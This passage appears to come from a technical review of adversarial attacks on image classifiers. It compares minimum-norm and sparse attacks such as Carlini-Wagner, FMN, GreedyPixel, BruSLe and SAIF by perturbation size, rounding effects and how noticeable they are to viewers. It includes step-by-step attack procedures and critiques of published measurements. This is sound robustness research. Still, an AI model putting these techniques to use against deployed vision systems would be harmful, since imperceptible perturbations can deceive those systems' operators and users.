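An L1 version also exists, but it has the problem shown in the fourth row. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) tested it on an ImageNet classifier and fooled the model almost every time by changing 0.037% of the pixels. But the changes could push pixels outside the valid range, and clipping them back cut the success rate to 13%. To fix this, *SparseFool* uses the approach in the last row. It moves the coordinate with the largest weight as far as necessary or until it reaches its bound, then goes on to the next largest.

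DeepFool stops at the first misclassified image it reaches, and later attacks found misclassified images much closer to the original. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner measured an average L2 distance of 0.91 for DeepFool and 0.32 for their own attack.

### Carlini and Wagner's attack

The L2 version of Carlini and Wagner's attack replaces the hard condition with a penalty:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

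The attacker picks a target label, and f measures how far its score is below the highest score among the other labels. Once the target label scores highest, f is zero. The first term alone then moves the image back towards the original until the target label is about to lose its top score. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as an oscillation around the boundary.

The constant c sets the weight of the error term relative to the distance term. In the four-coordinate example, a c of 0.01 gives changes of 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005, which move the score by only 0.11. The attack fails because larger changes would add more to the distance term than they would remove from the error term. From a c of about 0.0145 upwards, the minimum is exactly the L2 solution in the table. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that values below 0.1 rarely worked, while values above 1 always worked but gave larger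 perturbations, because the error term then dominates gradient descent and the distance term has little effect. They search for the smallest c that succeeds. Only this search and a fixed number of gradient steps for each c determine when the attack stops.

Their L-infinity version needed a different penalty. Adding ‖δ‖∞ directly worked badly because this norm depends only on the largest change. If one coordinate has moved by 0.5 and another by almost as much, gradient descent reduces the first while the second grows, and the two keep alternating as the largest. So the attack penalises every change above a threshold τ, lowers τ by a tenth whenever all the changes are below it, and stops when they no longer are. It doesn't penalise changes below τ, so the penalty doesn't force coordinates to either the threshold or zero.

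For L0, the attack runs the L2 version repeatedly. After each run, it freezes the pixel that contributed least. It stops when changing the remaining pixels can no longer cause the error.

### The fast minimum-norm attack

Searching for c is slow. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduces FMN, which avoids this search by reintroducing a budget and adjusting it as the attack runs. FMN can minimise the L0, L1, L2 or L-infinity norm, and each iteration has two parts.

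The first part adjusts ε. Until the attack has found an error, it estimates the distance to the boundary from the gradient and sets ε to match. In the linear example, that estimate is 0.16/8 = 0.02, which is exactly right. After the first success, ε shrinks by a small percentage whenever the current image fools the model and grows whenever it doesn't. The percentage starts at 5% or 30% and falls to 0.01% by the end. (*HO-FMN* (2024), a paper on tuning the attack's settings, describes a start with ε at infinity, so that the first steps meet no constraint.)

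The second part updates δ by taking a step along the gradient and then projecting the result back into the current budget. Projecting means clipping for L-infinity, and keeping the largest changes and setting the rest to zero for L0. The attack runs for a fixed number of iterations, 1,000 in the paper's main tests, and returns the smallest successful perturbation it found.

FMN steps along the gradient itself, not its sign, so coordinates with small gradients move less in each step. The L-infinity version's first steps are still large enough that clipping should leave many coordinates at the attack's current ε. These steps have an L2 length between 10 and 1,000, and a length of 10 spread over a CIFAR-10 image is already a typical change of 46 levels per coordinate. The resulting perturbation can be heavily saturated relative to the ε that FMN settled on but have no saturated coordinates relative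 to a nominal 8/255.

### Sizes on real networks

Pintor and colleagues ran FMN under all four norms on a CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained against L-infinity attacks. The sizes below are medians over 1,000 images, using the best of several settings for each image.

| Norm minimised | Median size | Equivalent on 3,072 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 8 | 0.26% of coordinates changed |
| L1 | 3.04 | average change of 0.25 levels |
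| L2 | 0.61 | PSNR of 39.2 dB |
| L-infinity | 0.032 | no change above 8.2 levels |

How far the changes stay below the limit depends on the model as well as the attack. In the last row, the median image needs 8.2 levels, slightly more than the usual budget of 8, so a minimum-norm attack on a network this resistant leaves almost none of the budget unused. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, Carlini and Wagner needed an average L-infinity distance of 0.013, or 3.3 levels, to reach a randomly chosen label, and 0.0092, or 2.3 levels, to reach the easiest one.

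More recent measurements show how much the L0 figures depend on the attack. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025), in *σ-zero*, attacked another adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Their own L0 attack, σ-zero, changed a median of 11 coordinates, while FMN changed 26 and EAD, an attack built on the L1 norm, changed 90. On a second network the medians were 15, 33 and 360, respectively. All of these are small shares of the 3,072 coordinates, but an L0 figure from one attack is only an upper bound on the minimum number of coordinates that must change.

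### What rounding does to success

A perturbation that ends at the boundary has no margin, so rounding to whole levels can undo it. In the linear example, with changes measured in levels, the score has to move by 40.8 to cross the boundary. Rounding turns the L-infinity solution into 5, 5, 5, 5, the L2 solution into 7, 4, 2, 2, and the capped L1 solution into 8, 4, 0, 0. Each rounded solution moves the score by only 40, so the classifier returns to the correct label. Rounding doesn't affect the sign attack, which moves the score by 64.

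DeepFool's extra 2% would keep the L2 solution adversarial after rounding, because its first change would grow from 7.4 to 7.6 levels and round up to 8. It wouldn't be enough for the L-infinity solution, where 5.2 still rounds to 5. Raising any coordinate by one more level would be enough in all three cases. Carlini and Wagner make changes of this kind to repair their solutions after rounding, and they report that the repair never failed. *DMS* proposes rounding each value in the direction that raises the loss, which would turn 5.1 into 6.

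Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on real networks. They compared attacks including DDN (an L2 attack that FMN builds on) and an iterated sign attack, giving each 100 gradient steps.

| Attack | Images | Success, real values | Success, whole levels | Mean L2, real values | Mean L2, whole levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | CIFAR-10 | 97% | 87% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Carlini and Wagner | ImageNet | 100% | 97% | 1.87 | 2.57 |
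| DDN | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| DDN | ImageNet | 100% | 100% | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Iterated sign | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 3.53 | 3.53 |

Carlini and Wagner's attack ran here with a single value of c, far fewer steps than usual, and without the repair, so its losses are probably worse than an attacker would accept. DDN rounds after every step, which kept its success rate but increased its distance by 54% on ImageNet. The sign attack's typical change was about 16 levels, so rounding made no visible difference.

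Some published results depend entirely on real-valued output. Pintor and colleagues report that, with an L-infinity budget of 0.0004 (a tenth of a level), FMN fooled an ImageNet network on 55.2% of images and PGD on 51.0%. If the original image has whole-level values, rounding the altered image to save it would erase every one of these perturbations.

Rounding to 8 bits can also make a very small perturbation sparse, even if it changed every coordinate before rounding. In a saved image, a coordinate either stays the same or changes by at least one level, so the support share can't exceed the mean squared change, measured in squared levels. A 299 by 299 colour image at DDN's average distance of 0.43 can have at most about 12,000 changed coordinates, or 4.5% of the total. The largest possible support share is 100% at a PSNR of 48.1 dB and falls by a factor of ten with every further 10 dB.

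### Comparing PSNR with a fixed-budget attack

When a paper compares the PSNR of a minimum-norm attack with that of PGD at 8/255, the difference comes mostly from their stopping rules. In the linear example, the sign attack and the smallest L-infinity solution move in the same direction, so the 3.9 dB difference in PSNR comes entirely from how far each one moves.

The gap would reverse if the score had to move by 0.30. The sign attack would reach only 0.251 and fail, with a PSNR of 30.1 dB. The minimum-norm attack would succeed by moving every coordinate by 0.0375, or 9.6 levels, with a PSNR of 28.5 dB. It would look cruder because it increases the perturbation until it succeeds.

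A similar problem affects DeepFool's main comparison. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that FGSM's perturbations were about 25 times as large as DeepFool's in L2 norm, a gap of roughly 28 dB. But they gave FGSM the same budget for every image, the smallest that fooled the model on 90% of them, so images that needed far less still received the full amount. The gap therefore reflects both DeepFool's better directions and its ability to stop early, and the figures don't separate the two.

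Averaging over successes alone also distorts the mean distance, because it leaves out the hard images on which the attack fails. Zhang and colleagues report that DDN with 20 steps succeeded on 82% of MNIST images at a mean distance of 1.40. With 100 steps, it succeeded on all of them at 1.41. The mean distances alone don't show this improvement. The first row of the rounding table has the same flaw, since the mean stayed at 0.38 even though a tenth of the images dropped out.

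A fair comparison of attacks holds either perturbation size or success rate fixed. Minimum-norm attacks make it easy to compare success rates at a fixed size, because one run gives a distance for every image, and the success rate at any ε is the share of distances below it. A fixed-budget attack needs a search over ε to find those distances. For this search, *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 102 attack implementations, starts L-infinity attacks at a budget of 1/255, doubles it after a failure or halves it after a success, and then narrows down the smallest ε that works for each image. It scores each attack by how close it comes to the smallest perturbations that any attack found, with 100% as a perfect match.

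With a search over ε, fixed-budget attacks were four of the five best L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10. A version of APGD, one of the PGD variants in AutoAttack, led with 97.6%, while DeepFool scored 46.8%. Carlini and Wagner had found a similar result in a smaller comparison. On CIFAR-10, an iterated sign attack with a search over ε reached the easiest wrong label at an average distance of 0.0078, compared with 0.0092 for their own L-infinity attack. Sign attacks are therefore good at finding small L-infinity perturbations when they are run with such a search, and their low PSNR at 8/255 comes largely from the size of that budget.

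The surplus can also be useful. In the linear example, it let the sign attack survive rounding. Carlini and Wagner gave their attack a setting, κ, for the margin by which it should cross the boundary, because examples with more margin fooled a second model more often. A PSNR comparison between attacks with different margins is therefore also unmatched, even if both attacks fool the original model on every image.

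## Attacks that change few pixels: GreedyPixel and learned masks

GreedyPixel leaves budget unused by leaving most pixels unchanged, whereas minimum-norm attacks do so by keeping changes small. GreedyPixel moves every pixel it changes by the full ε in all three channels.

### How GreedyPixel works

Wang and colleagues built GreedyPixel mainly for black-box attacks. The attacker needs the target model's scores and a surrogate, which is a second model whose gradient they can compute. The attacker tries to lower the margin, the true label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. The target model misclassifies the image once the margin falls below zero.

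1. Compute the gradient of the margin on the surrogate, add up its absolute values over the three channels of each pixel, and rank the pixels from largest to smallest.
2. At the top-ranked pixel, query the target model with all eight combinations of +ε and −ε across red, green and blue.
3. Keep the combination that gives the lowest margin, provided it beats the current one. Otherwise leave the pixel as it was.
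4. Move to the next pixel, and stop when the model errs or the queries run out.

Suppose ε is 4 levels and the margin is 1.0. At the first pixel, each level of red lowers the margin by 0.05, each level of green raises it by 0.02 and each level of blue lowers it by 0.01. The best of the eight combinations is (+4, −4, +4), which lowers the margin by 4 × 0.08 = 0.32. Blue contributes little but changes as much as red, because the attack can't leave one channel unchanged while changing the others. If the model responds linearly, the best combination is always set by the sign of the gradient at that pixel. GreedyPixel then amounts to FGSM applied to one pixel at a time, starting with the most useful pixels.

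The corner search of Moon and colleagues also chooses between +ε and −ε, but it starts with the whole image saturated. GreedyPixel starts from the unchanged image and stops as soon as the model misclassifies it, so its sparsity comes from the starting point and the stopping rule. Without clipping, GreedyPixel's saturation share, support share and u are equal.

Wang and colleagues state that after one full pass over the image, no change to a single pixel can lower the margin further. That would be true if pixels affected the margin independently, but in a neural network the best choice for the first pixel may differ after a thousand others have changed. Only a full pass that changes nothing would show that no single-pixel change can help. In practice, most attacks stop long before completing one pass.

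### How many pixels it changes

Each pixel takes eight queries, so the query count gives an upper limit on the number of changed pixels. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255, the black-box attack fooled an undefended network on every image with 1,997 queries on average, enough for about 250 of the 1,024 pixels. When the attack ranked pixels by the target's own gradient, it needed 1,510 queries, enough for about 189 pixels. On ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, the black-box attack reached 99.9% success with 23,003 queries on average, enough for 5.7% of the pixels.

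These averages imply that u is at most 0.24 on CIFAR-10 and 0.057 on ImageNet, so the PSNR is at least 42.2 and 48.5 dB, respectively. AutoAttack's histograms at the same budget gave 37.2 and 38.5 dB.

The averages hide a wide spread. When Wang and colleagues restricted the white-box attack to the top-ranked 10% of pixels on CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 50.3% of images. With 30% of pixels it succeeded on 90.3%, and with half of them on 98.6%. (Their tests against defences ran for 20,000 queries without early stopping, enough to visit every CIFAR-10 pixel twice, so those perturbations may not be sparse at all.)

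### Image quality at the same budget

The cleanest comparison with a dense attack, AutoAttack, is the white-box test on ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier. Both attacks had a budget of 4/255 and fooled the model on every image, but GreedyPixel's images were closer to the originals. Their SSIM was 0.997, compared with 0.955 for AutoAttack. Their LPIPS, where lower is better, was 0.0006, compared with 0.0343. GreedyPixel took 23.2 seconds per image, about nine times as long as AutoAttack.

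Part of that gap probably comes from the size of the budget. Wang and colleagues held ε at 4/255 and did not look for the smallest ε at which AutoAttack would still succeed. Changing every coordinate by one level gives a PSNR of 48.1 dB, about the same as GreedyPixel's black-box examples. Undefended ImageNet models often fail under changes that small. Pintor and colleagues fooled one such model on about half of its images with changes of a tenth of a level, before rounding. A dense attack with a smaller budget might well match GreedyPixel on PSNR, but it would still spread its changes over smooth areas, where SSIM penalises them most.

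### BruSLe: few pixels with no limit on size

*BruSLeAttack* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2024) describes BruSLe, an attack that limits how many pixels change but not how much each one changes. It first creates a random image in which every channel of every pixel is either 0 or 255, then searches for a fixed number of pixels to copy from that image into the photograph. In each round it swaps some of the chosen pixels for others and keeps the new set if it brings the model closer to an error. It learns from past swaps which pixels matter most, tends to keep those, and favours new positions where the random colour differs most from the original.

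Replacing very few pixels can be enough to change a model's label. In one BruSLe example, 80 replaced pixels made a ResNet-50 label a minibus as a warplane, while fooling a vision transformer, a different type of network, took 220. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a paper on a defence against attacks that use a model's scores, still treats BruSLe as the state of the art among sparse attacks of this kind.

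A BruSLe perturbation can have almost the same PSNR as a fully saturated one. Wang and colleagues ran BruSLe with 50 changed pixels per ImageNet photograph, or 0.1%. If those pixels start out mid-grey, each of their coordinates moves by about 127.5 levels. The mean squared change over the image is then 16.2, which gives a PSNR of 36.0 dB. Moving every coordinate in the photograph by 4 levels gives 36.1 dB.

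### What viewers noticed

People can easily tell those two patterns apart. Wang and colleagues showed 30 participants with varying eyesight adversarial images in random order and asked which ones they could not distinguish from the originals. The table gives the ImageNet results and the similarity scores for the same attacks on ResNet-50. GFCS is a black-box attack that combines surrogate gradients with queries.

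| Attack | Limit on size | SSIM | LPIPS | Images judged unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreedyPixel, white-box | 4/255 | 0.997 | 0.0006 | 49 of 50 |
| GreedyPixel, black-box | 4/255 | about 1 | 0.0002 | 49 of 50 |
| GFCS | 4/255 | 0.978 | 0.0229 | 43 of 50 |
| AutoAttack | 4/255 | 0.955 | 0.0343 | 38 of 50 |
| GreedyPixel, black-box | none | 0.985 | 0.0232 | 20 of 50 |
| BruSLe | none | 0.977 | 0.0616 | 2 of 50 |

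At 4/255, viewers judged 49 of 50 GreedyPixel images unchanged, compared with 38 of 50 for AutoAttack, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. The sparse attack was harder to see, but a heavily saturated perturbation can also escape notice when ε is small. Removing the 4/255 limit affected visibility much more than changing the number of pixels did. Without the limit, GreedyPixel used 980 queries on average, enough to change at most 122 pixels, and viewers spotted most of its images. BruSLe changed only 50 pixels, and viewers spotted nearly all of its images.

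SSIM ranks BruSLe above AutoAttack, but viewers ranked them the other way around. BruSLe leaves almost every window of the image untouched, so its average SSIM stays high even though the few bright dots are easy to notice. LPIPS ranks that pair as viewers did, but it puts unlimited GreedyPixel above AutoAttack, and viewers disagreed with that ranking too, by a wide margin.

People noticed more changes in the smaller CIFAR-10 images. They judged 46 of 50 white-box GreedyPixel images unchanged, compared with 32 for AutoAttack and none for BruSLe. Wang and colleagues don't explain how they combined 30 people's answers into one verdict per image, so the exact counts deserve less weight than the ranking of the attacks.

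### Keeping changes out of smooth areas

A single ε allows the same change in clear sky as in gravel. Croce and Hein replaced it with a separate limit for each coordinate, based on how much the image varies nearby. They compute the standard deviation of a pixel and its left and right neighbours, then of the pixel and its neighbours above and below, and define σ as the square root of the smaller value. In a colour image, a coordinate with value x can change by at most κσx, where κ is a setting (0.4 in their CIFAR-10 tests).

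For example, a pixel might have a value of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, with horizontal neighbours at 0.4 and 0.6 and vertical ones at 0.3 and 0.7. The horizontal standard deviation is the smaller of the two, at about 0.08, and its square root is about 0.29. The pixel may change by 0.4 × 0.29 × 0.5, or about 15 levels. If all its neighbours were also 0.5, it could not change.

Taking the smaller of the two deviations protects straight edges as well. Along a vertical edge, such as the side of a building, the image varies from left to right but not from top to bottom, so the smaller deviation is zero. The attack also scales all three channels of a pixel by a common factor times their σ, which mostly changes the brightness and changes the hue little.

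In one of Croce and Hein's photographs, changing 0.04% of the pixels with no limit on the size of each change left obvious dots. Changing 2.7% of the pixels under a uniform cap also left visible marks. With the local limits, changing the same share left no marks that Croce and Hein could see, even when they magnified the image.

The local limits make the attack weaker. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network with 88.4% accuracy, the sparse version of PGD reduced accuracy to 7.0% when it could change up to 10 pixels by any amount. With the local limits, it reduced accuracy only to 27.6%, even though it could change up to 100 pixels. The limits also make budget use harder to measure, because one coordinate can be at its limit of 3 levels while its neighbour is at its limit of 15, and a saturation share computed with a single ε would miss both.

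Croce and Hein's paper also contains the eight-way test that GreedyPixel uses. Their CornerSearch attack tries all eight ±ε combinations at every pixel of the original image, ranks the results, then combines high-ranking changes at random until the model errs. On a 224 by 224 photograph, the first stage alone takes about 401,000 queries, roughly 17 times GreedyPixel's average for a whole attack. GreedyPixel avoids most of these queries because it keeps each useful change as soon as it finds one and stops at the first error. The surrogate's ranking saves only a little more, reducing the average on CIFAR-10 from 2,220 queries with a random pixel order to 1,997.

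### SAIF: optimising the mask and the changes together

With full access to the model, an attacker can use gradients to decide which coordinates to change as well as how far. Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues (2022), in *SAIF*, write the perturbation as a product, δ = s · p, taken coordinate by coordinate. Here p holds changes between −ε and +ε, and s is a mask with values between 0 and 1 that add up to at most k. (The limit on the sum makes the mask sparse. It is a different constraint from the one in L1 attacks, which Shirian and colleagues test with a cap on each coordinate.)

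SAIF optimises p and s with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm. At each step, it finds the best extreme values for the current gradient, which are +ε or −ε for each entry of p, 1 for the k most useful entries of s, and 0 for the rest of s. It then moves p and s part of the way towards those values. At full length, the first three steps cover 71%, 58% and 50% of the distance, but SAIF shortens any step that doesn't improve the objective.

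If an entry of p starts at zero and its update sign stays the same, it reaches 71%, 88% and 94% of ε after one, two and three steps. If the sign flips at the fourth step, the entry drops to 7%, whereas PGD would move it back by only one fixed step. Because SAIF averages extreme values and never clips, its coordinates approach the limit without reaching it. If the mask entry has followed the same path as p, the product of the two after three steps is 88% of ε, or 8.8 levels when ε is 10.

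Imtiaz and colleagues also ran the same Frank-Wolfe optimiser without the mask, and it changed every coordinate at budgets of 10, 100 and 255 levels. The sparsity therefore comes from the constraint on the mask, not from Frank-Wolfe.

They varied ε and k together, which lets us compare perturbations of different shapes at about the same success rate. These results are for Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier that takes images with 268,203 coordinates. The last two columns assume that all k coordinates are at the limit.

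| ε (levels) | k | Share of coordinates | Success | Largest total change (levels) | Lowest PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.37% | 89.0% | 10,000 | 52.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.037% | 90.0% | 10,000 | 42.4 |
| 255 | 50 | 0.019% | 90.1% | 12,750 | 37.3 |

The permitted total change is similar in all three rows, as we would expect if the model were roughly linear with similar weights at the chosen coordinates. PSNR squares each change before averaging, so it is highest for the row with many small changes. The sparsest of these equally successful attacks has the worst PSNR, by up to 15 dB.

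For comparison, AutoAttack changed about 98% of coordinates at each of the three budgets. SAIF also did better than other sparse attacks in most of the settings Imtiaz and colleagues tried. At ε = 10 and k = 1,000, SAIF succeeded on 89.0% of images, compared with 40.5% for GreedyFool and 38.9% for SparseFool, two earlier methods. Some of that lead may come from how changes were counted. GreedyFool and SparseFool normally count pixels, but Imtiaz and colleagues counted coordinates for every attack, so altering all three channels of a pixel used three of the 1,000 allowed changes.

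Other attacks with masks don't cap the size of the changes. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) penalizes the largest changes instead, so the attacker does not have to pick an ε for each image. The saturation share of such a perturbation is undefined unless someone chooses an ε afterwards.

### Generators that learn a mask

SAIF solves a new optimisation problem for every image, which took about 15 seconds on ImageNet. A generator is a neural network that learns from many images in advance and then produces a perturbation for a new one in a single pass. Sparse generators output a mask and a set of changes, and their training minimises

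adversarial loss + λ × sparsity loss

where λ sets how strongly the training discourages changed pixels. The difficulty is that nobody knows in advance what share of pixels a given λ will produce. Song and Jung (2026), in *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, followed a generator called GPG through its training. With a target of 10% of pixels, its density stayed between 15% and 18% until they reset λ by hand for the last three epochs, or passes through the training data.

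Their alternative adjusts λ automatically. After each epoch, it calculates the relative error of the average density against its target. With a 10% target, a density of 30% gives an error of +2 and a density of 5% gives −0.5. A positive error raises λ and a negative one lowers it, with some momentum from earlier adjustments. The error cannot fall below −1, so the method raises λ quickly and lowers it slowly.

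All three generators that Song and Jung tested came within one percentage point of the target on average. This doesn't limit each image, so a perturbation can change more pixels on harder images as long as it changes fewer on easier ones. Without the feedback, more than 60% of the perturbations from GPG and from TSAA, another generator, changed more than 10% of the pixels.

Song and Jung therefore also scored the attacks with a per-image limit, counting any perturbation above it as a failure. The figures below are average success rates at ε = 10/255 on ten ImageNet models that the generators were not trained against.

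| Generator | Mean density, fixed λ | Mean density, feedback | Success at 10% limit, fixed λ | Success at 10% limit, feedback | Success at 12% limit, fixed λ | Success at 12% limit, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPG | 11.7% | 10.8% | 8.0% | 13.7% | 13.5% | 19.6% |
| TSAA | 10.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% | 15.7% | 11.4% | 22.2% |
| EGS-TSSA | 10.2% | 10.9% | 9.5% | 9.0% | 13.4% | 13.3% |

Limiting the density of each image's perturbation, rather than the average density, reverses the usual ranking. When only average density counted, GPG with a fixed λ had 33.0% success on the five convolutional networks among the ten models, against at most 20.3% for attacks that optimise each image separately. With a strict 10% limit per image on all ten models, the best of those separate attacks reached 13.6% and GPG reached 8.0%. Much of GPG's loss comes from perturbations that slightly exceed the limit,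 since raising it to 12% increases GPG's success to 13.5%.

Feedback helped GPG and TSAA in two ways. Song and Jung attribute 2.6 of GPG's 5.8 extra percentage points to changes in which images met the limit, and the other 3.2 to better attacks on the same images. For TSAA, the corresponding gains were 3.8 and 5.5 points. EGS-TSSA did not benefit. It can change pixels only in regions that the original model's features mark as important, and adjusting λ can't change those regions. Even with feedback, all three generators control only the average, and Song and Jung leave per-image limits to future work.

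### Confining ordinary attacks to part of the image

An attacker can also fix the mask in advance. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise*, confined FGSM, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack to a central region of the image. They attacked Inception-v3 on 50 ImageNet photographs, using regions they describe as 100%, 75%, 50% and 25% of the pixels.

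If the changes keep the same size, the mean squared change falls in proportion to the number of coordinates changed. Compared with changing every coordinate, changing three quarters of them raises PSNR by 1.2 dB, changing half raises it by 3.0 dB, and changing a quarter raises it by 6.0 dB.

Reddy and Gujral's PSNR figures can't be used to test this prediction. The largest change they report, for FGSM in the smallest region, is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ percent. FGSM's budget of 0.05 implies a starting PSNR of about 26 dB, so a 6 dB gain would be an increase of about 23%. Their formula may be part of the problem. It divides the squared maximum pixel value by N, but PSNR requires dividing by the mean squared change. The paper describes N as "noise energy" and elsewhere uses it for the array of changes. Using the sum of squares would lower every value by the same 54 dB and leave the 6 dB gain intact, so that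 error alone doesn't explain the tiny figures.

Their figures for the mean absolute change are more useful. FGSM moves every coordinate in the region equally far, so the mean change should shrink in proportion to the region's area. If the stated sizes of 75%, 50% and 25% were areas, the mean change would have fallen by 25%, 50% and 75%. It fell by 43%, 74% and 94%. The remaining 57%, 26% and 6% are almost exactly the squares of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, so the stated sizes probably describe the region's side length rather than its area.

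| Stated region | Area implied by FGSM | Predicted gain, stated region (dB) | Predicted gain, implied area (dB) | FGSM success | PGD success | Carlini and Wagner success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 76% | 100% | 82% |
| 75% | 57% | +1.2 | +2.5 | 72% | 100% | 88% |
| 50% | 26% | +3.0 | +5.9 | 60% | 84% | 82% |
| 25% | 6% | +6.0 | +12.0 | 22% | 36% | 72% |

(For FGSM, success meant halving the model's confidence. The other two had to change the label within 250 steps.)

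The other two attacks compensated for the smaller region with larger changes. In the smallest region, the mean change fell by 70% for PGD and 60% for Carlini and Wagner's attack, much less than the 94% for FGSM. If that region covered 6% of the image and the changes within each perturbation were about equal in size, PSNR would have fallen by about 1.5 dB for PGD and 4 dB for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Even if the region covered 25%, PSNR would have risen by only about 4.5 dB and 2 dB, respectively, still short of 6.0 dB.

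Reddy and Gujral's PGD runs probably did not enforce the stated budget of 0.02. The stated step of 0.01 gives a range from −0.01 to +0.01 after one update, and the budget allows that range to double at most, but they report that it grew to nearly four times its original width.

Their method comes from *Regional Image Perturbation Reduces Lp Norms of Adversarial Examples* (Ozbulak, Peck and colleagues, 2020), which deliberately leaves out the cap. Ozbulak and colleagues ran an iterated sign attack with steps of about one level, made examples on one ImageNet model, and kept those that also fooled a second. Confining the changes to a central square with 16% of the pixels should add 7.9 dB if the changes stay the same size. Across the six pairs of models, the average L2 distances correspond to gains of only 0.5 to 5.7 dB, and the average largest change rose from 0.02–0.07 to 0.06–0.15.

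The position of the region also mattered. When the attack could change only a thin frame around the edge, about 17% of the pixels, the average L2 distance for examples made on AlexNet that also fooled ResNet-50 rose from 6.39 with the whole image available to 10.1, which lowers the PSNR by about 4 dB.

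## L1 attacks with a cap: how much concentration they need

Attacks confined to a small region often made larger changes there. An L1 budget lets an attacker freely trade the number of changed coordinates for the size of each change, because it limits only the sum of the absolute changes. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a total of 4 is enough to change four coordinates from 0 to 1, or about 127 coordinates by 8/255 each. L1 attacks usually produce patterns closer to the first, with large changes to a few coordinates. Shirian and colleagues tested whether the attacks need this concentration by keeping the total fixed and tightening a cap on each coordinate's change.

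### Why an L1 budget rewards large changes

Under an L1 budget, unlike an L-infinity one, all coordinates share the same total. With the gradient from the FGSM example, (5, 0.01, −0.3, 0), and a total of 8 levels, using all 8 on the first coordinate raises the loss by about 40, while using 2 on each coordinate raises it by at most about 10.6.

In a real image, the first coordinate soon reaches the limit of its range. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) derives the best step when pixel values must stay in range. As in SparseFool, the step moves coordinates to their bounds (here black or full brightness), largest gradient first, until the total runs out. If pixel values are spread evenly over the range, a coordinate can move by half the range on average, so a total of 12 covers about 25 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 coordinates. A cap of 16 levels limits each coordinate further, so the same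 total covers about 190.

An L1 attack that ignored the pixel range would move one coordinate per step, which is very slow. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, avoid this with an attack called SLIDE, which moves only the coordinates with the largest gradients at each step (the top 1% by default), all by the same amount. It skips coordinates that are already black or fully bright if the step would push them out of range.

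Croce and Hein's own attack, L1-APGD, changes that percentage as it runs. It starts by moving 20% of the coordinates per step. At regular intervals, it resets the number to two thirds of the coordinates changed in the best perturbation so far. Its stronger version also spends the first 60% of its steps under budgets two or three times the real one, then shrinks the result to fit. With 100 steps, it lowered accuracy further than SLIDE on 11 of 12 CIFAR-10 models. The broad early steps may also explain why, as Zhong and colleagues note, the L1 version of AutoAttack, which includes L1-APGD, finds non-sparse perturbations that SLIDE misses.

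### Enforcing both limits at once

A step can break the cap, the total or both. Shirian and colleagues correct it by finding the closest perturbation, in L2 distance, that satisfies both limits:

1. Clip every change to the cap and the valid pixel range. If the total is now within budget, stop.
2. Otherwise, go back to the unclipped changes, shrink each one towards zero by the same amount λ, and clip again.
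3. Add up the absolute changes. If the total is too large, raise λ, and if it is too small, lower λ.

They find λ by bisection, which halves the range of possible values at each step. Suppose the proposed changes are 20, 9, 5 and 2 levels, the cap is 8 and the total may be at most 16. Clipping alone gives 8, 8, 5 and 2, a total of 23. Subtracting a λ of 10 from each change before clipping leaves 8, 0, 0 and 0, which is well under the limit, while a λ of 2.5 leaves 8, 6.5, 2.5 and 0, which is 1 over. The search converges to a λ of 3, which gives 8, 6, 2 and 0.

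Enforcing the limits one after the other gives a worse answer. Meeting the total without a cap requires λ = 6.5, which leaves changes of 13.5, 2.5, 0 and 0. Clipping then reduces the first change to 8, leaving about a third of the budget unused. Croce and Hein found the same kind of waste in SLIDE and another earlier L1 attack, both of which enforced the total before the pixel range. Enforcing the two limits together made the attacks stronger in almost every case they tried.

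### How tight the cap can be

Shirian and colleagues attacked six classifiers trained without adversarial training, two each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (images of the same size in 100 classes) and ImageNet. They ran three attacks on each classifier, which gave 18 settings. The attacks were L1-APGD, SLIDE and the L1 version of FMN, the minimum-norm attack that adjusts its budget as it runs. The total L1 budget was 4 for the CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet. They tried caps of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 255 levels, where 255 means no cap.

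The table gives the tightest cap, in levels, that kept at least 95% of the attack's uncapped success.

| Images | Model | L1-APGD | SLIDE | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 8 | 32 | 8 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| ImageNet | Vision transformer | 4 | 8 | 16 |

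At these caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their uncapped success, though the selection rule already guaranteed at least 95%. The largest change fell by a median of 80%, and effective support rose by 177%. The more important result is that the caps are low, with a median of 8 levels. This result is somewhat weaker if the attacks must keep 99% of their success, which raises the median cap to 32 levels, with five settings needing 64.

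SLIDE's results are also harder to interpret than the other two because its uncapped runs used the original two-stage correction, while its capped runs used the exact one. The exact correction uses the budget better, which may have hidden some of the harm from the cap.

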